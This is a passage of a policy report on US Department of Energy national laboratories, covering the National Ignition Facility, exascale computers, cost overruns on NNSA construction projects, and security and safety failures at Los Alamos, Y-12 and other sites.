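The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore is among the laboratories' best-known scientific successes and their most expensive delayed projects. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* (2024) describes the facility's purpose as supporting the nuclear stockpile through experiments at very high energy densities, including fusion ignition. These experiments let scientists check their computer models of nuclear weapons without detonating one.

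The idea of using a laser to start fusion dates from the 1960s. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the physicist John Nuckolls had predicted a laser could do it with about 1,000 joules of energy. The laboratory eventually needed about two million.

NIF fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can that holds a capsule of hydrogen fuel. The can converts the light into X-rays, which heat the capsule's outer layer until it blows off. This drives the rest of the capsule inward and squeezes the fuel until hydrogen nuclei combine and release energy.

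Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion* gives the cost of the National Ignition Facility as $3.5 billion. In the 1990s the Department of Energy planned to build it for roughly a third of that and finish in the early 2000s, although the early estimate did not cover all the same costs. Livermore completed it in 2009. GAO investigated in 2000 and blamed the overrun on both poor management at the laboratory and weak federal oversight.

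NIF missed its 2012 deadline for ignition. On August 8, 2021, an experiment released 1.3 megajoules, about five times the energy the capsule had absorbed but still less than the laser had delivered. The previous record was 0.17 megajoules. On December 5, 2022, NIF for the first time produced more fusion energy than the laser had delivered to the target. The table uses figures from Laser Focus World's *National Ignition Facility achieves fusion ignition* (2022) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* (2026).

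| Experiment | Laser energy delivered | Fusion energy released | Energy released per unit delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2022 | 2.05 megajoules | 3.15 megajoules | 1.54 |
| April 7, 2025 | 2.08 megajoules | 8.6 megajoules | 4.13 |

Between these two experiments, NIF set a record of 5.2 megajoules in February 2024. Livermore credits the much higher result in 2025 to a better-made target and improved laser delivery. The laser energy was almost the same as in 2022, so the increase came from using that energy better.

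NIF is still far from being a power station. Firing the laser takes roughly 300 megajoules of electricity, about 35 times the fusion energy released in the 2025 experiment. The usual measure of gain leaves out this electricity because it compares the fusion energy only with the laser energy that reaches the target. That is a reasonable test of the physics, and *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) plots scientific energy gain over time for fusion experiments. But gain is of little use in judging whether NIF was worth its price to the weapons program, which depends on classified comparisons with weapons models.

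The project continued through Livermore's change of operator in 2007, the cost overrun and a ten-year delay past its 2012 target. Long-term government funding and a stable scientific staff were therefore essential. The history does not show that a contractor was essential, since a government-run laboratory with the same funding might also have persisted.

### Exascale supercomputers

The national laboratories have obtained three exascale computers, each able to perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. Computer companies built the machines, working closely with the laboratories. Scientists use them to study subjects such as climate, materials and nuclear weapons, and to train AI models.

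Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer passed one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) on a standard speed test in May 2022. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with processors from AMD. Livermore's El Capitan, from the same companies, reached about 1.7 exaflops in November 2024 and became the world's fastest publicly ranked computer.

The Department of Energy had prepared for these purchases by paying several companies to develop faster processors, memory and networks, and the companies also contributed their own money. Meanwhile, laboratory scientists rewrote their programs for the new machines, because software has to divide a problem among a fast computer's processors to make good use of its speed.

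Argonne's Aurora went less smoothly because the laboratory could adapt its plans but relied on Intel for the chips. Intel was originally supposed to supply a smaller computer in 2018, but it dropped the processor the design depended on. The department changed the order to an exascale machine, and Aurora did not reach exascale speed until 2024.

These computers are strong evidence that the laboratories can specify difficult equipment and use it well, but weaker evidence for contractor operation, because a government-run laboratory can also buy from AMD or Intel. A machine that does well on the speed test may still be much slower on a particular scientific problem.

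### How much credit contractor operation deserves

Jaffe and Lerner thought their results made the contractor-operated model look more credible than its critics had suggested, but they compared the laboratories with universities, not with laboratories the government runs itself.

Government-run research is large enough to be worth comparing with the work of the federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). *New Survey Reveals Extent of Federal R&D Spending* (Fera, 2024) reported nearly $35 billion of research at 470 federal facilities in fiscal year 2022. The FFRDCs spent $26 billion that year. But most government-run laboratories have different missions, and many are much smaller, so comparing papers or patents per dollar would have the same problems as comparing Los Alamos with Berkeley.

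The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the Commerce Department runs, shows that civil servants can do outstanding research. Four of its physicists shared Nobel Prizes between 1997 and 2012. Two of them worked at JILA, which NIST runs jointly with the University of Colorado, so close ties to a university may have helped, as they seem to have at some contractor-operated laboratories. NIST has these ties without hiring the university to manage the whole agency.

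The 2015 commission was less impressed by research at the National Energy Technology Laboratory, but that laboratory has a divided role, so it is a poor test of how government employment affects research.

Contractor operation also creates some obstacles to working with universities. At a workshop that the National Academies described in 2005, participants compared the Department of Energy's laboratories with those of NIST and the Defense Department. Only the Department of Energy's speakers reported serious accounting and contracting problems in their university work. Participants attributed these partly to the use of outside contractors, since money from different sources came with different restrictions. The problems were milder when a university ran the laboratory.

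The workshop relied on a few presentations and discussions, so it cannot show how common these problems were, but it suggests that hiring a contractor does not automatically free scientists from bureaucracy. The department's laboratories also had stricter controls on foreign visitors than the Defense Department's own laboratories.

Money, expensive shared equipment and decades of work on the same problems explain much of what the laboratories have achieved. Contractor operation may have helped them hire and keep the people who did that work, as its founders intended, but the studies of papers, patents and local growth do not measure that benefit. The best evidence about operators suggests that laboratories run by universities spread knowledge better than those run by companies, but it comes mainly from a few laboratories doing relatively open research.

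## Cost overruns in construction projects

The National Ignition Facility cost roughly three times its early estimate, and several newer projects have exceeded their estimates by much larger amounts. A lab's operator usually manages construction there and hires subcontractors for much of the work, but the government pays for most overruns.

### From mission need to baseline

The Department of Energy manages most projects above $50 million under Order 413.3B, which requires senior officials to approve each stage. These approvals are called critical decisions.

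| Critical decision | What officials approve | Cost figure at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission need | A rough range |
| 1 | The preferred solution | A preliminary range |
| 2 | The baseline | One approved figure |
| 3 | The start of construction | The baseline |
| 4 | Completion and the move to operations | Close to the final cost |

The mission need must describe something the department cannot do, without proposing a particular building. Staff then compare solutions, and the operator develops a design for the chosen one. NNSA normally combines the second and third decisions. More expensive projects need more senior approval, and the Deputy Secretary of Energy decides on those of $750 million or more.

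A project's baseline is its approved scope, cost and completion date. The cost includes a "management reserve" for risks that are the contractor's responsibility, such as errors and accidents, and a "contingency" for outside events, such as new regulations. A project therefore overruns its approved cost only after it has used up these allowances.

GAO measures an overrun as the current cost estimate minus the original baseline. This leaves out any increase before the baseline was set, which can be the larger part of the total increase. The department can also approve a new, higher baseline, after which the project is officially on budget again. GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) reported that in April 2025, 13 NNSA projects were meeting their current baselines, but nine of them had exceeded their original ones.

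NNSA does not always notify Congress of the increases promptly. By law, it must notify the defense committees within 30 days of determining that a defense construction project with a baseline above $65 million will exceed that baseline by more than 25 percent. In a separate review in September 2025, GAO found that seven of 14 projects had passed this threshold and that NNSA had sent notices for only two, both late.

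### The High-Risk List and the 2026 assessment

The Department of Energy has been on GAO's High-Risk List since 1990. In 2009 GAO narrowed the listing to NNSA and nuclear cleanup, dropping the Office of Science because that office had improved its project management. In February 2025 GAO judged that NNSA had met one of the five criteria for removal, leadership commitment, and partially met the other four.

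GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) examined 28 major NNSA projects, each expected to cost at least $100 million, with a total expected cost of more than $30 billion. For the 16 projects with cost and schedule baselines, the combined overrun grew from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and the combined delay grew from 9 years to 30.

Two buildings of the Uranium Processing Facility at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee account for almost 80 percent of the overrun. The table groups the 16 projects using GAO's figures.

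| Projects | Original baselines | Overrun | Overrun as a share of baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two uranium buildings | $5.91 billion | $3.79 billion | 64% |
| Eight others reporting overruns | $3.33 billion | $1.04 billion | 31% |
| Six reporting no overrun | $5.00 billion | None | 0% |
| Total | $14.25 billion | $4.82 billion | 34% |

The 14 projects other than the two uranium buildings were about $1 billion, or 12 percent, over their baselines. This much lower percentage depends on six projects with no reported overrun. Three of these had only just received baselines, and NNSA was already revising the plans for the other three. The average overrun among the other eight projects was 31 percent.

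The 30-year figure is also a sum of the delays to individual projects. It includes about 12 years for the two uranium buildings, although they are being built at the same time and the plant as a whole is six years late.

GAO's total excludes projects run by Naval Reactors because they do not fall under the same order. Naval Reactors is the part of NNSA that Norman Augustine cited as a success. One of its projects, a facility in Idaho for handling spent fuel from warships, is on its fifth baseline, and its cost has risen from $1.7 billion to $4.5 billion.

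NNSA gave GAO three main causes for the overruns: inadequate project management by operators, poor work by the vendors and subcontractors they supervised, and higher prices for equipment and materials. NNSA has an interest in blaming its contractors, but the history of the uranium plant supports much of this account. It also shows that federal managers were partly at fault.

### The Uranium Processing Facility

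Y-12 processes enriched uranium for nuclear weapons and for the Navy's reactor fuel. In 2004 NNSA began planning a new facility to replace four old buildings there, at an estimated cost of $1.1 billion. By 2010 the estimate had risen to between $4.2 billion and $6.5 billion, and the Army Corps of Engineers then challenged NNSA's figures with its own cost estimate. In June 2012 NNSA dropped the work of three of the buildings from the plan and kept the most urgent part, replacing Building 9212, a uranium plant from 1945.

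Two months later NNSA found that the planned equipment would not fit into the new building. It blamed the contractor for mismanaging its subcontractors' work and estimated that raising the roof would cost another $540 million.

Consolidated Nuclear Security took over the operation of Y-12 in July 2014. Bechtel, which later lost its place at Los Alamos, is the project's main construction contractor, according to the trade magazine ENR. In March 2018 the department approved a baseline cost of $6.5 billion and a completion date of December 2025.

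Large federal projects use a method called earned value management to detect trouble early. It compares the budgeted value of the work completed so far with what that work actually cost and with how much the schedule called for. GAO described several practices that made these figures unreliable at Y-12:

- Around July 2020, when the project was clearly behind, staff moved unfinished tasks to later dates. It then appeared to be on schedule until May 2021.
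- By April 2021 the operator had used $367 million of its $412 million management reserve, with more than four years of work left. This made the gap between planned and actual costs look smaller.
- The operator paid for some work, such as testing, from general accounts, so the system could not track those tasks to completion.

The operator reported the large cost increase in July 2022, three months after the department submitted its budget for the next year. NNSA had to ask Congress to move about $200 million from other work.

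Federal staff at Y-12 should have caught the problem sooner. The department's project management office found that they had imposed no consequences when the operator ignored its procedures. The Y-12 staff disputed this, citing several assessments they had done since 2019. But in their own review of lessons learned, they acknowledged that project leaders had trusted their impressions and their relationship with the contractor more than the data.

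NNSA attributed about $770 million of the increase to subcontractors, whose work became more complicated and less efficient as late deliveries kept changing the plans. Labor shortages and procurement costs added more than $330 million. Pandemic precautions directly cost only $34 million, though the pandemic also disrupted supplies. NNSA never produced a full breakdown of the increase.

In December 2024 the department approved a new baseline of $10.35 billion, with completion in January 2032 and full operation in 2034. It estimated a 70 percent chance of meeting this baseline, down from 85 percent for the previous one, which it had missed. An independent review had proposed $10.5 billion and a later finish, with 95 percent confidence, but NNSA's project officials wanted a tighter target to put pressure on the operator. Meanwhile, keeping Building 9212 running safely from 2026 through 2035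 will cost about $463 million.

The estimate has risen by $9.25 billion since 2004, for a facility that will do much less than NNSA first planned. Only $3.85 billion of this counts as an overrun, because the rest came before the 2018 baseline.

### The Savannah River plutonium plant

The Savannah River Plutonium Processing Facility in South Carolina will make pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. NNSA chose to create it by converting an unfinished plant for disposing of surplus plutonium, a project the government had canceled, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Seeks $410M For South Carolina Pit Plant in FY ’20*.

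In June 2021, NNSA approved a preliminary cost range for the Savannah River Plutonium Processing Facility (SRPPF). GAO put the top of that range at $10.65 billion in a July 2026 review, although its February assessment gave $11.1 billion for the main building. NNSA's fiscal year 2027 budget request raised the possible total to $25 billion. On October 20, 2026, ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026) reported the first approved baseline, which was $23.5 billion for the main building.

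The main building therefore costs more than twice the highest estimate from 2021, yet its official overrun is zero. The increase of at least $12 billion is more than double the combined overrun GAO counted for all 16 projects. The figure of "more than $30 billion" for NNSA's major projects is now out of date, because the main building and the 16 projects that already had baselines alone come to over $42 billion.

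NNSA had loosened its usual rules to speed up the work. The order normally requires a design to be 90 percent complete before a project of this kind gets a baseline. In October 2024, NNSA lowered this threshold to 60 percent for the main building and allowed construction to begin without a baseline. Mello (2026), a critic's table of budget figures, lists about $6.7 billion for the plant's design and construction through fiscal year 2026, before NNSA had committed to a total cost.

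Starting construction early can save time if the first jobs are simple, such as preparing the site. But it also makes the project harder to cancel or redesign once there is a realistic cost estimate. The time savings were smaller than NNSA hoped, because the operator delivered design packages late. In May 2025 the operator submitted a package for an independent cost estimate, but officials found it inadequate for that purpose. By early 2026 they expected the design to be closer to 90 percent complete anyway.

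GAO reported that the operator had missed performance targets and had trouble hiring qualified design engineers. NNSA also changed its requirements, asking for more space for future work and a design in which one broken machine could not stop production.

The plant's training center, where workers will practice without nuclear material, is a clearer example of the sponsor driving up the cost. NNSA decided that the center's equipment should closely match the main building's, and the estimate rose from $370 million to over $2 billion. In August 2025, NNSA dropped some requirements for the gloveboxes, the sealed compartments in which workers handle plutonium, and the cost fell significantly.

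*Nuclear Watchdog Sues for Plutonium Pit Production "Special Study"* (Coghlan, 2026) reports that the department has studied how well NNSA leads and manages pit production, but that Nuclear Watch New Mexico had to sue for a copy.

### Why the Office of Science did better

The Office of Science uses the same kind of contract as NNSA and some of the same operators, such as Battelle and the University of California. Yet in 2008 GAO found that the Office of Science had kept most of its projects on time and within budget.

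GAO partly credited frequent peer reviews, in which outside experts examine a project's design, cost and management. Reviewers found problems early enough for them to be fixed. The reviews also let people who build accelerators or laboratories at one site learn from those at another.

The Office of Science's projects are also easier. In January 2026 it had 38 active projects with a combined cost of up to $16.6 billion, or about $440 million each. NNSA had 37, with a combined cost of up to $42.3 billion, or about $1.1 billion each, and that total still included the old estimate for the plutonium plant. Most of the Office of Science's projects do not handle plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and its staff often build newer versions of machines they already know. For example, it upgraded the power of a neutron source at Oak Ridge for $272 million.

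The evidence favoring the Office of Science dates from 2008. GAO's 2026 reviews do not include an overrun total for the office to compare with NNSA's $4.8 billion, so the office's advantage could now be larger or smaller.

### The March 2025 memorandum

Energy Secretary Chris Wright thought the approval rules made laboratory buildings too expensive. His memorandum, published in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Acts to Remove Red Tape, Accelerate Mission Execution* (2025), raised the threshold for delegating authority over a project from $50 million to $300 million. For projects between $300 million and $1 billion, it limited independent reviews to specific critical decisions if the project was going well. Projects above $1 billion still had to follow all the existing rules. The memorandum also extended the simpler safety rules that NNSA was already using for construction subcontractors.

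Wright told Fox News that laboratory leaders had complained of paying 60 percent more for a building than an ordinary business across the street would pay. He blamed safety rules stricter than the normal federal standard, which he said discouraged good contractors and left fewer bidders.

The explanation is plausible for offices and ordinary laboratories, and the 2015 laboratory commission also wanted normal standards for work without serious hazards. But Wright cited no data for the 60 percent figure, which came from managers who wanted fewer rules. Checking it would require comparing similar buildings, since a laboratory may also ask for better security or more complicated equipment. Wright accepted that plutonium and other dangerous or sensitive work justified extra rules.

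The department has applied the memorandum unevenly. The Office of Science let laboratory directors approve the critical decisions for 20 projects at nine laboratories, and it can withdraw that authority if a project goes badly. It kept control of eight other projects for reasons such as nuclear hazards, staff shortages and poor performance. NNSA refused to delegate approval for any of its projects. Its lawyers concluded that these approvals are inherently governmental, so nobody outside the federal government can give them. Laboratory directors work for the operator, so when the Office of Science delegates approval, the operator's own employee decides whether its project is ready to proceed.

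In July 2026 GAO warned that delegation could weaken federal oversight, and that fewer reviews could lead to unreliable estimates and late discovery of problems. Officials expect the memorandum to end the requirement for yearly peer reviews because they take place between critical decisions, though managers could still request them. GAO thought these reviews had helped the Office of Science succeed.

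Officials at the Office of Science replied that the directors had already been reviewing the same documents, so a second federal approval added little. They also wanted their staff to spend more time on troubled projects. These arguments are reasonable, but the office had not estimated how much money or time the change would save. GAO recommended that both the department and NNSA set specific goals and measure the results. The department agreed and plans to compare streamlined projects with traditional ones by September 30, 2027. As of March 2026, it had put the formal revision of the order on hold.

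The memorandum has little effect on the largest overruns. In GAO's February data, NNSA projects with a current cost of $300 million or less accounted for only about $374 million of the $4.8 billion overrun. That was still 27 percent of those projects' original baselines, so small projects at the weapons sites were not especially well managed. Operators also have trouble with even smaller jobs. Inkstick's *How Much Does US Nuclear Construction Really Cost* describes a GAO review that recommended NNSA make sure its operators' policies follow commercial best practices for estimating costs.

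### Contractor operation or nuclear construction?

Nuclear construction is expensive whoever manages it. The buildings must meet strict safety codes and withstand earthquakes, and the operators need specialized engineers and equipment. At Los Alamos, several projects are competing for gloveboxes from a small number of qualified vendors. The uranium and plutonium plants are also nearly unique, so builders cannot base their estimates on the cost of a recent similar plant.

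But NNSA has also gone over budget on buildings that do not process nuclear material. A high-explosives laboratory at Pantex was 32 percent over its original baseline, and a project to shrink the high-security area at Y-12 was 66 percent over. By comparison, the main uranium building was 57 percent over. Working inside a guarded weapons plant probably adds to the cost of any building, but some of the overruns must come from poor estimating and management.

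Contractor operation makes overruns easier to hide. The operator knows about problems first, produces the figures that federal staff rely on, and gets most of its extra costs back. At Y-12 this delayed the bad news by at least a year. The Office of Science's record suggests that frequent reviews by outside experts can control this problem, at least on simpler projects. The sponsor also has to know what it wants and what that should cost. A critic quoted by ENR doubted that NNSA had the expertise to scope projects this large.

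The overruns on the weapons plants are a poor guide to what an AI laboratory would cost, because it would mostly need data centers, which do not have to contain plutonium and can be priced against many recent commercial examples. NNSA already buys its supercomputers under a separate order that lets it settle some requirements later. At Savannah River, it has chosen Amentum to negotiate a lease for developing an AI data center, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). An AI laboratory would still face much the same risk that its operator would report problems late to a sponsor with too few experts to notice.

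None of these comparisons tests whether the government would build more cheaply by managing construction itself. NNSA plans to have the Army Corps of Engineers finish an administrative building at the plutonium plant in place of a private contractor. But that building has a baseline of $93 million and involves no nuclear work, so it is too small and simple to answer that question.

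## Safety and security failures

Operators that were slow to report construction problems have also been slow to report missing secrets and unsafe work. Most of the well-documented cases come from Los Alamos. Critics of contractor operation think it leaves nobody clearly responsible for preventing such failures. Defenders reply that plutonium and weapons secrets are dangerous under any management, and that these sites must publish mistakes that a private company could keep quiet.

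### The Wen Ho Lee case

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born engineer, joined Los Alamos in 1978 and worked on computer codes used in weapons design. *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (Specter, 2000) quotes prosecutors as saying that in 1993 and 1994 he assembled 19 collections of weapons files on the laboratory's secure network, moved them to an unsecured computer and copied 17 of them onto nine portable tapes.

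In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 felony counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data, 39 of which carried a possible life sentence. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, as the Congressional Research Service's *China* points out. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national defense information, and the government dismissed the other 58. Summaries of the case often get this outcome wrong. Lucibella and Levine, for example, wrote that all the charges were eventually dropped.

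The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records that Lee admitted using an unsecured computer in 1994 to copy a file onto a tape. He also admitted that he knew he was not allowed to have the tape outside his division's secure area and that he deliberately failed to hand it over. He was sentenced to the 278 days he had already spent in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The judge thought the length was not unjust, but he apologized for the conditions and said the executive branch had misled him about the danger of releasing Lee.

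The Justice Department and the FBI defended all 59 counts. In their *Statement for the Record*, they argued that court rulings had made it hard to prove the charges without revealing nuclear secrets at trial. Accounts also differ on how secret the files were. The indictment described them as Secret and Confidential, while the Congressional Research Service notes that they were not classified at the time. They had carried a provisional marking for data not yet reviewed, and officials classified them later.

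The laboratory had a good chance to stop Lee at the start. In 1993 a monitoring system for unusual computer use flagged his transfers. Specter faults the laboratory's computer staff and a Department of Energy official for ignoring the warnings. Nobody told the FBI, which opened an investigation of Lee in 1994 for other reasons. An automatic alarm would protect AI model files no better if nobody were required to respond to it.

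Federal agencies then made further mistakes. The FBI asked the Energy Department's counterintelligence team leader for access to Lee's computer, but the team leader did not know that Lee had signed a form consenting to monitoring. In 1997 the Justice Department declined to seek a surveillance warrant. In December 1998 the Energy Department had a security company give Lee a polygraph test, and the examiners wrongly reported that he had passed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), Lee later said the missing tapes were still in his office on the day of the test. The Justice Department concluded in its own review that the FBI could have discovered his copying in 1996, or even 1994.

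The operator's staff therefore missed the first warning, but the government made most of the later errors. The FBI and the Justice Department would have handled the investigation even if the government had run Los Alamos itself.

### The missing hard drives

On May 7, 2000, while Lee was in jail, staff at Los Alamos noticed that two hard drives were missing from a vault. The drives may have been gone since January. They belonged to an emergency team that disables nuclear devices, and they held information that could have helped somebody build a nuclear weapon. The rules required staff to tell senior managers within eight hours, but the laboratory's director did not learn of the loss until June 1. On June 16 the drives turned up behind a photocopier, outside the vault but within the secure area.

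Baker and Hamilton (2000), in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, reviewed the incident for the President and the Energy Secretary. They could not establish who had moved the drives or whether anyone had copied them. They found the department's security rules rigorous but so numerous that they could be confusing.

The bigger problem was disagreement over who was in charge of security. Laboratory managers thought the department was, especially after it appointed a "security czar," while some department officials thought the laboratory was. The laboratory's security staff believed the emergency team was exempt from their normal supervision. The University of California's contract clearly made the university responsible, but a former chair of its advisory committee on the laboratories told the reviewers he was unaware of this.

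This is the best evidence that contractor operation can blur responsibility. But at least five offices at the department's headquarters also had a part in Los Alamos security, so the government created much of the confusion itself.

After the Lee case, employees feared that reporting a mistake could lead to prosecution, which made matters worse. Baker and Hamilton recommended ending the department's "zero tolerance" policy so that people would report lapses early. They also wanted the laboratory to consider encrypting such drives and requiring staff to sign them in and out of the vault.

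### The 2004 shutdown

On July 7, 2004, Los Alamos staff reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what happened. On July 16, the director suspended all but a few critical activities at the laboratory.

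The disks had never existed, and staff had only recorded bar codes for them, according to the Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). The FBI reached the same conclusion. The Associated Press' *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reported that the laboratory might have discovered this quickly if two employees had not falsified an inventory sheet to show that the disks were there.

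The director also had real safety problems to consider. The laboratory recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year before the shutdown, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002. In one incident, a crane hit an overhead power line and nearly killed several workers.

To resume work after the stand-down at Los Alamos, managers sorted 384 activities by risk, and the more dangerous ones needed more reviews before they could restart (GAO, *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2005).

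| Risk | Number of activities | When they resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as office work | 341 | All by August 18, 2004 |
| Moderate, such as light laboratory work | 25 | All by December 16, 2004 |
| High, such as work with nuclear materials | 18 | 78 percent by February 3, 2005, and the rest by May 27 |

The Los Alamos shutdown officially lasted more than ten months, although many employees were back at their normal jobs after one month. Some news reports, including SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005), said it lasted seven months, which is roughly when most of the dangerous work had restarted.

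The often-quoted cost of $370 million is an upper limit, and the laboratory's own estimate was $121 million. Neither figure is accurate, because for the first six months the laboratory did not record how many hours employees lost.

The two estimates used different methods. Suppose a unit's labor cost $10,000 a day and only its high-risk work, a tenth of the total, was still suspended. The laboratory would count $1,000 a day as the cost of the shutdown, while NNSA would count the full $10,000, even though most of the unit's staff were working. The laboratory also left out some administrative costs, which would have raised its total to about $155 million. The true cost was probably between that figure and NNSA's.

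The government reimbursed nearly all of it. NNSA challenged only $14.3 million, and separately cut the university's fee.

GAO found that almost all the laboratory's major programs had recovered by the end of fiscal year 2005. But some weapons programs had less time left to deal with unexpected test results. The delay added about $14 million to the cost of one plutonium project. The laboratory also canceled a training course for international nuclear inspectors, some of whom went to work without it.

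The shutdown brought some benefits. Staff identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, 430 of which they had to address before work could restart. They also destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central libraries. But attitudes were harder to change. In March 2005, several employees breathed in radioactive contamination after taking off their protective equipment in a contaminated area.

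Stopping all work at Los Alamos was an overreaction. Nearly 90 percent of the suspended activities were low-risk, and closing the disk vaults and the most dangerous facilities would have dealt with the urgent problems. The federal manager at Los Alamos had earlier discussed closing facilities one at a time, but he agreed with the director's decision to close them all. The department then stopped work with classified disks and drives at its other sites until staff had counted them. A search prompted by two disks that had never existed accounted for much of the $13.2 million those sites reported spending.

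### Classified files in a private home

In June 2006 a partnership that included Bechtel and the University of California took over Los Alamos. Eight weeks later, Jessica Quintana, a subcontractor's archivist who was scanning old documents, took classified files home. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Contractor Pleads Guilty to Removing Classified Information* (2007), she printed some of the files in a secure area. She copied others onto a USB drive and carried everything out in a backpack, reportedly to catch up on her work.

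Police found the drive and about 200 pages that October during a drug raid at her home, CBS News' *Ex-Los Alamos Worker To Face 1 Charge* reported. The laboratory had not discovered the loss. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

The department's inspector general found that some security rules were missing and that staff ignored or inconsistently applied others. He faulted both the laboratory and federal officials for inadequate monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *Security has major flaws*. The department could still penalize an operator that had lost the contract. It proposed fining the university $3 million and the new operator $300,000, presumably because most of the weaknesses dated from the university's time.

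SC Media reported that the laboratory afterwards disabled the USB ports on its classified computers, in some cases by gluing them shut. By early 2008 it had cut the number of classified disks and drives it had to track from 87,000 to 4,472. These changes are a better remedy than another warning to employees, because they leave fewer disks and drives to lose and fewer ways to take data out.

Quintana's case was one of many. GAO counted 57 incidents at Los Alamos between October 2002 and June 2007 in which classified information leaked or may have leaked. The department put 37 of them in its most serious category. The laboratory pointed to a recent decline in incidents, but GAO thought the period was too short to show a trend.

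GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2008) reported that physical security at Los Alamos had improved significantly under the new operator. A year later, GAO found that the laboratory still failed to check users' identities properly or encrypt some classified information, according to Nextgov's *Los Alamos National Lab again under fire for weak computer security* (2009).

### Spies, recruiters and hackers

A few laboratory employees have deliberately given secrets away. Peter Lee, a physicist unrelated to Wen Ho Lee, admitted in 1997 that he had told Chinese scientists about classified laser research he had done at Los Alamos. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report of the Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight* criticizes his sentence, which included a year in a halfway house, as too light.

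Marjorie Mascheroni, a former contract employee at Los Alamos, was sentenced in 2014 to a year and a day in prison. She had conspired to pass nuclear weapons data to an undercover FBI agent she believed was a Venezuelan official, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Worker Sentenced for Violating Atomic Energy Act* (2014). Her husband, a former weapons physicist at the laboratory, received five years.

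China's recruitment of lab scientists is harder to judge because much of it is legal. In 2022 Strider Technologies, a business intelligence firm, identified more than 150 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and later did research in China. Most had done unclassified work, and returning home is not espionage. But in 2020 a court sentenced Turab Lookman, a Los Alamos physicist, to five years' probation for lying about his contact with a Chinese recruitment program.

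Hackers have broken into both contractor-run and government-run networks. In 2011 Oak Ridge disconnected itself from the internet after employees opened a malicious email and intruders stole some data. In 2023 a group took personal information about some 45,000 people from a personnel system that an outside company hosted for Idaho National Laboratory. In July 2025 attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into NNSA's network, which federal officials run.

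### The break-in at Y-12

Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. They reached the building that stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium, where they painted slogans and hammered on the wall. They did not intend to steal anything, but armed attackers could have followed the same route.

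Y-12 had cameras, alarms and guards. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months. Guards had become used to false alarms, often caused by animals, and were slow to respond. Some heard the hammering and assumed it came from maintenance workers.

One company ran the plant and maintained its cameras, while another supplied the guards under a separate contract, so neither fully controlled the security system. Federal officials at the site knew about the backlog of repairs, but NNSA had told its staff to rely on contractors' own assurance systems and avoid interfering. After the break-in, NNSA put the guards under the plant operator's control and replaced several managers.

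Contracting contributed directly to this failure because the government divided one job between two companies and supervised both too lightly, although a single operator would still have needed to repair the cameras.

### The pause at the plutonium facility

Plutonium can start a chain reaction if too much of it is too close together. The resulting burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby, even without an explosion. Specialists therefore calculate how much plutonium workers may put in each place and how far apart the pieces must be. These limits are called criticality controls.

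In August 2011, technicians at the Los Alamos plutonium facility put eight plutonium rods side by side to take a photograph. This broke the spacing rules, and the supervisor who noticed told them to separate the rods instead of first clearing the room. Nobody was hurt. But many of the laboratory's criticality specialists left in the following months, partly because they thought managers did not take their advice seriously. In June 2013 the director stopped most plutonium work at the facility, and it took about three years to restart all of it.

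Federal officials had known about the weakness long before. GAO reported in early 2008 that the laboratory had recorded 19 incidents since 2003 that raised criticality concerns. In one, an area of the plutonium facility held 40 percent more of a contaminated solvent than the safety limit allowed. Only two of the laboratory's 19 nuclear facilities had safety documents that met the department's requirements. The laboratory had suspended operations at the plutonium facility over nuclear safety in September 2007.

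The operator was at fault for not keeping enough specialists or acting on their advice, and so was the sponsor, which let the work continue for years after it knew about the problem. The long pause was more justified than the 2004 shutdown because it applied to the building where the danger was. Still, the department reported in early 2017 that Los Alamos was not meeting its expectations for criticality safety.

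### The drum that burst

On February 14, 2014, a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in salt beds half a mile under southeastern New Mexico. The drum contained nitrate salts left over from plutonium work. Nitrates help other materials burn, so the laboratory's specialists had recommended mixing the salts with an absorbent that would not react, such as clay cat litter.

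The packing procedure instead called for an "organic" absorbent, and workers used cat litter made from wheat. Mixing nitrates with wheat is roughly like adding fuel to an oxidizer. Workers had also neutralized acidic liquid in the waste with an organic chemical. The mixture slowly heated until gas forced the drum open.

Several people could have caught the mistake:

- The operator's chemists did not properly review the change to the procedure.
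- The subcontractor's packers followed the procedure without establishing whether the ingredients were safe together.
- Federal and contractor staff who certified the waste for the repository did not check the new absorbent.
- Laboratory managers were trying to meet a deadline, agreed with the state, to remove thousands of drums by the middle of 2014.

Workers had packed hundreds of other drums in much the same way. At the repository, an air monitor detected the release and the ventilation system switched to its filters, but some contaminated air leaked around them. About 20 workers had low levels of internal contamination, and a small amount of radioactive material escaped outdoors.

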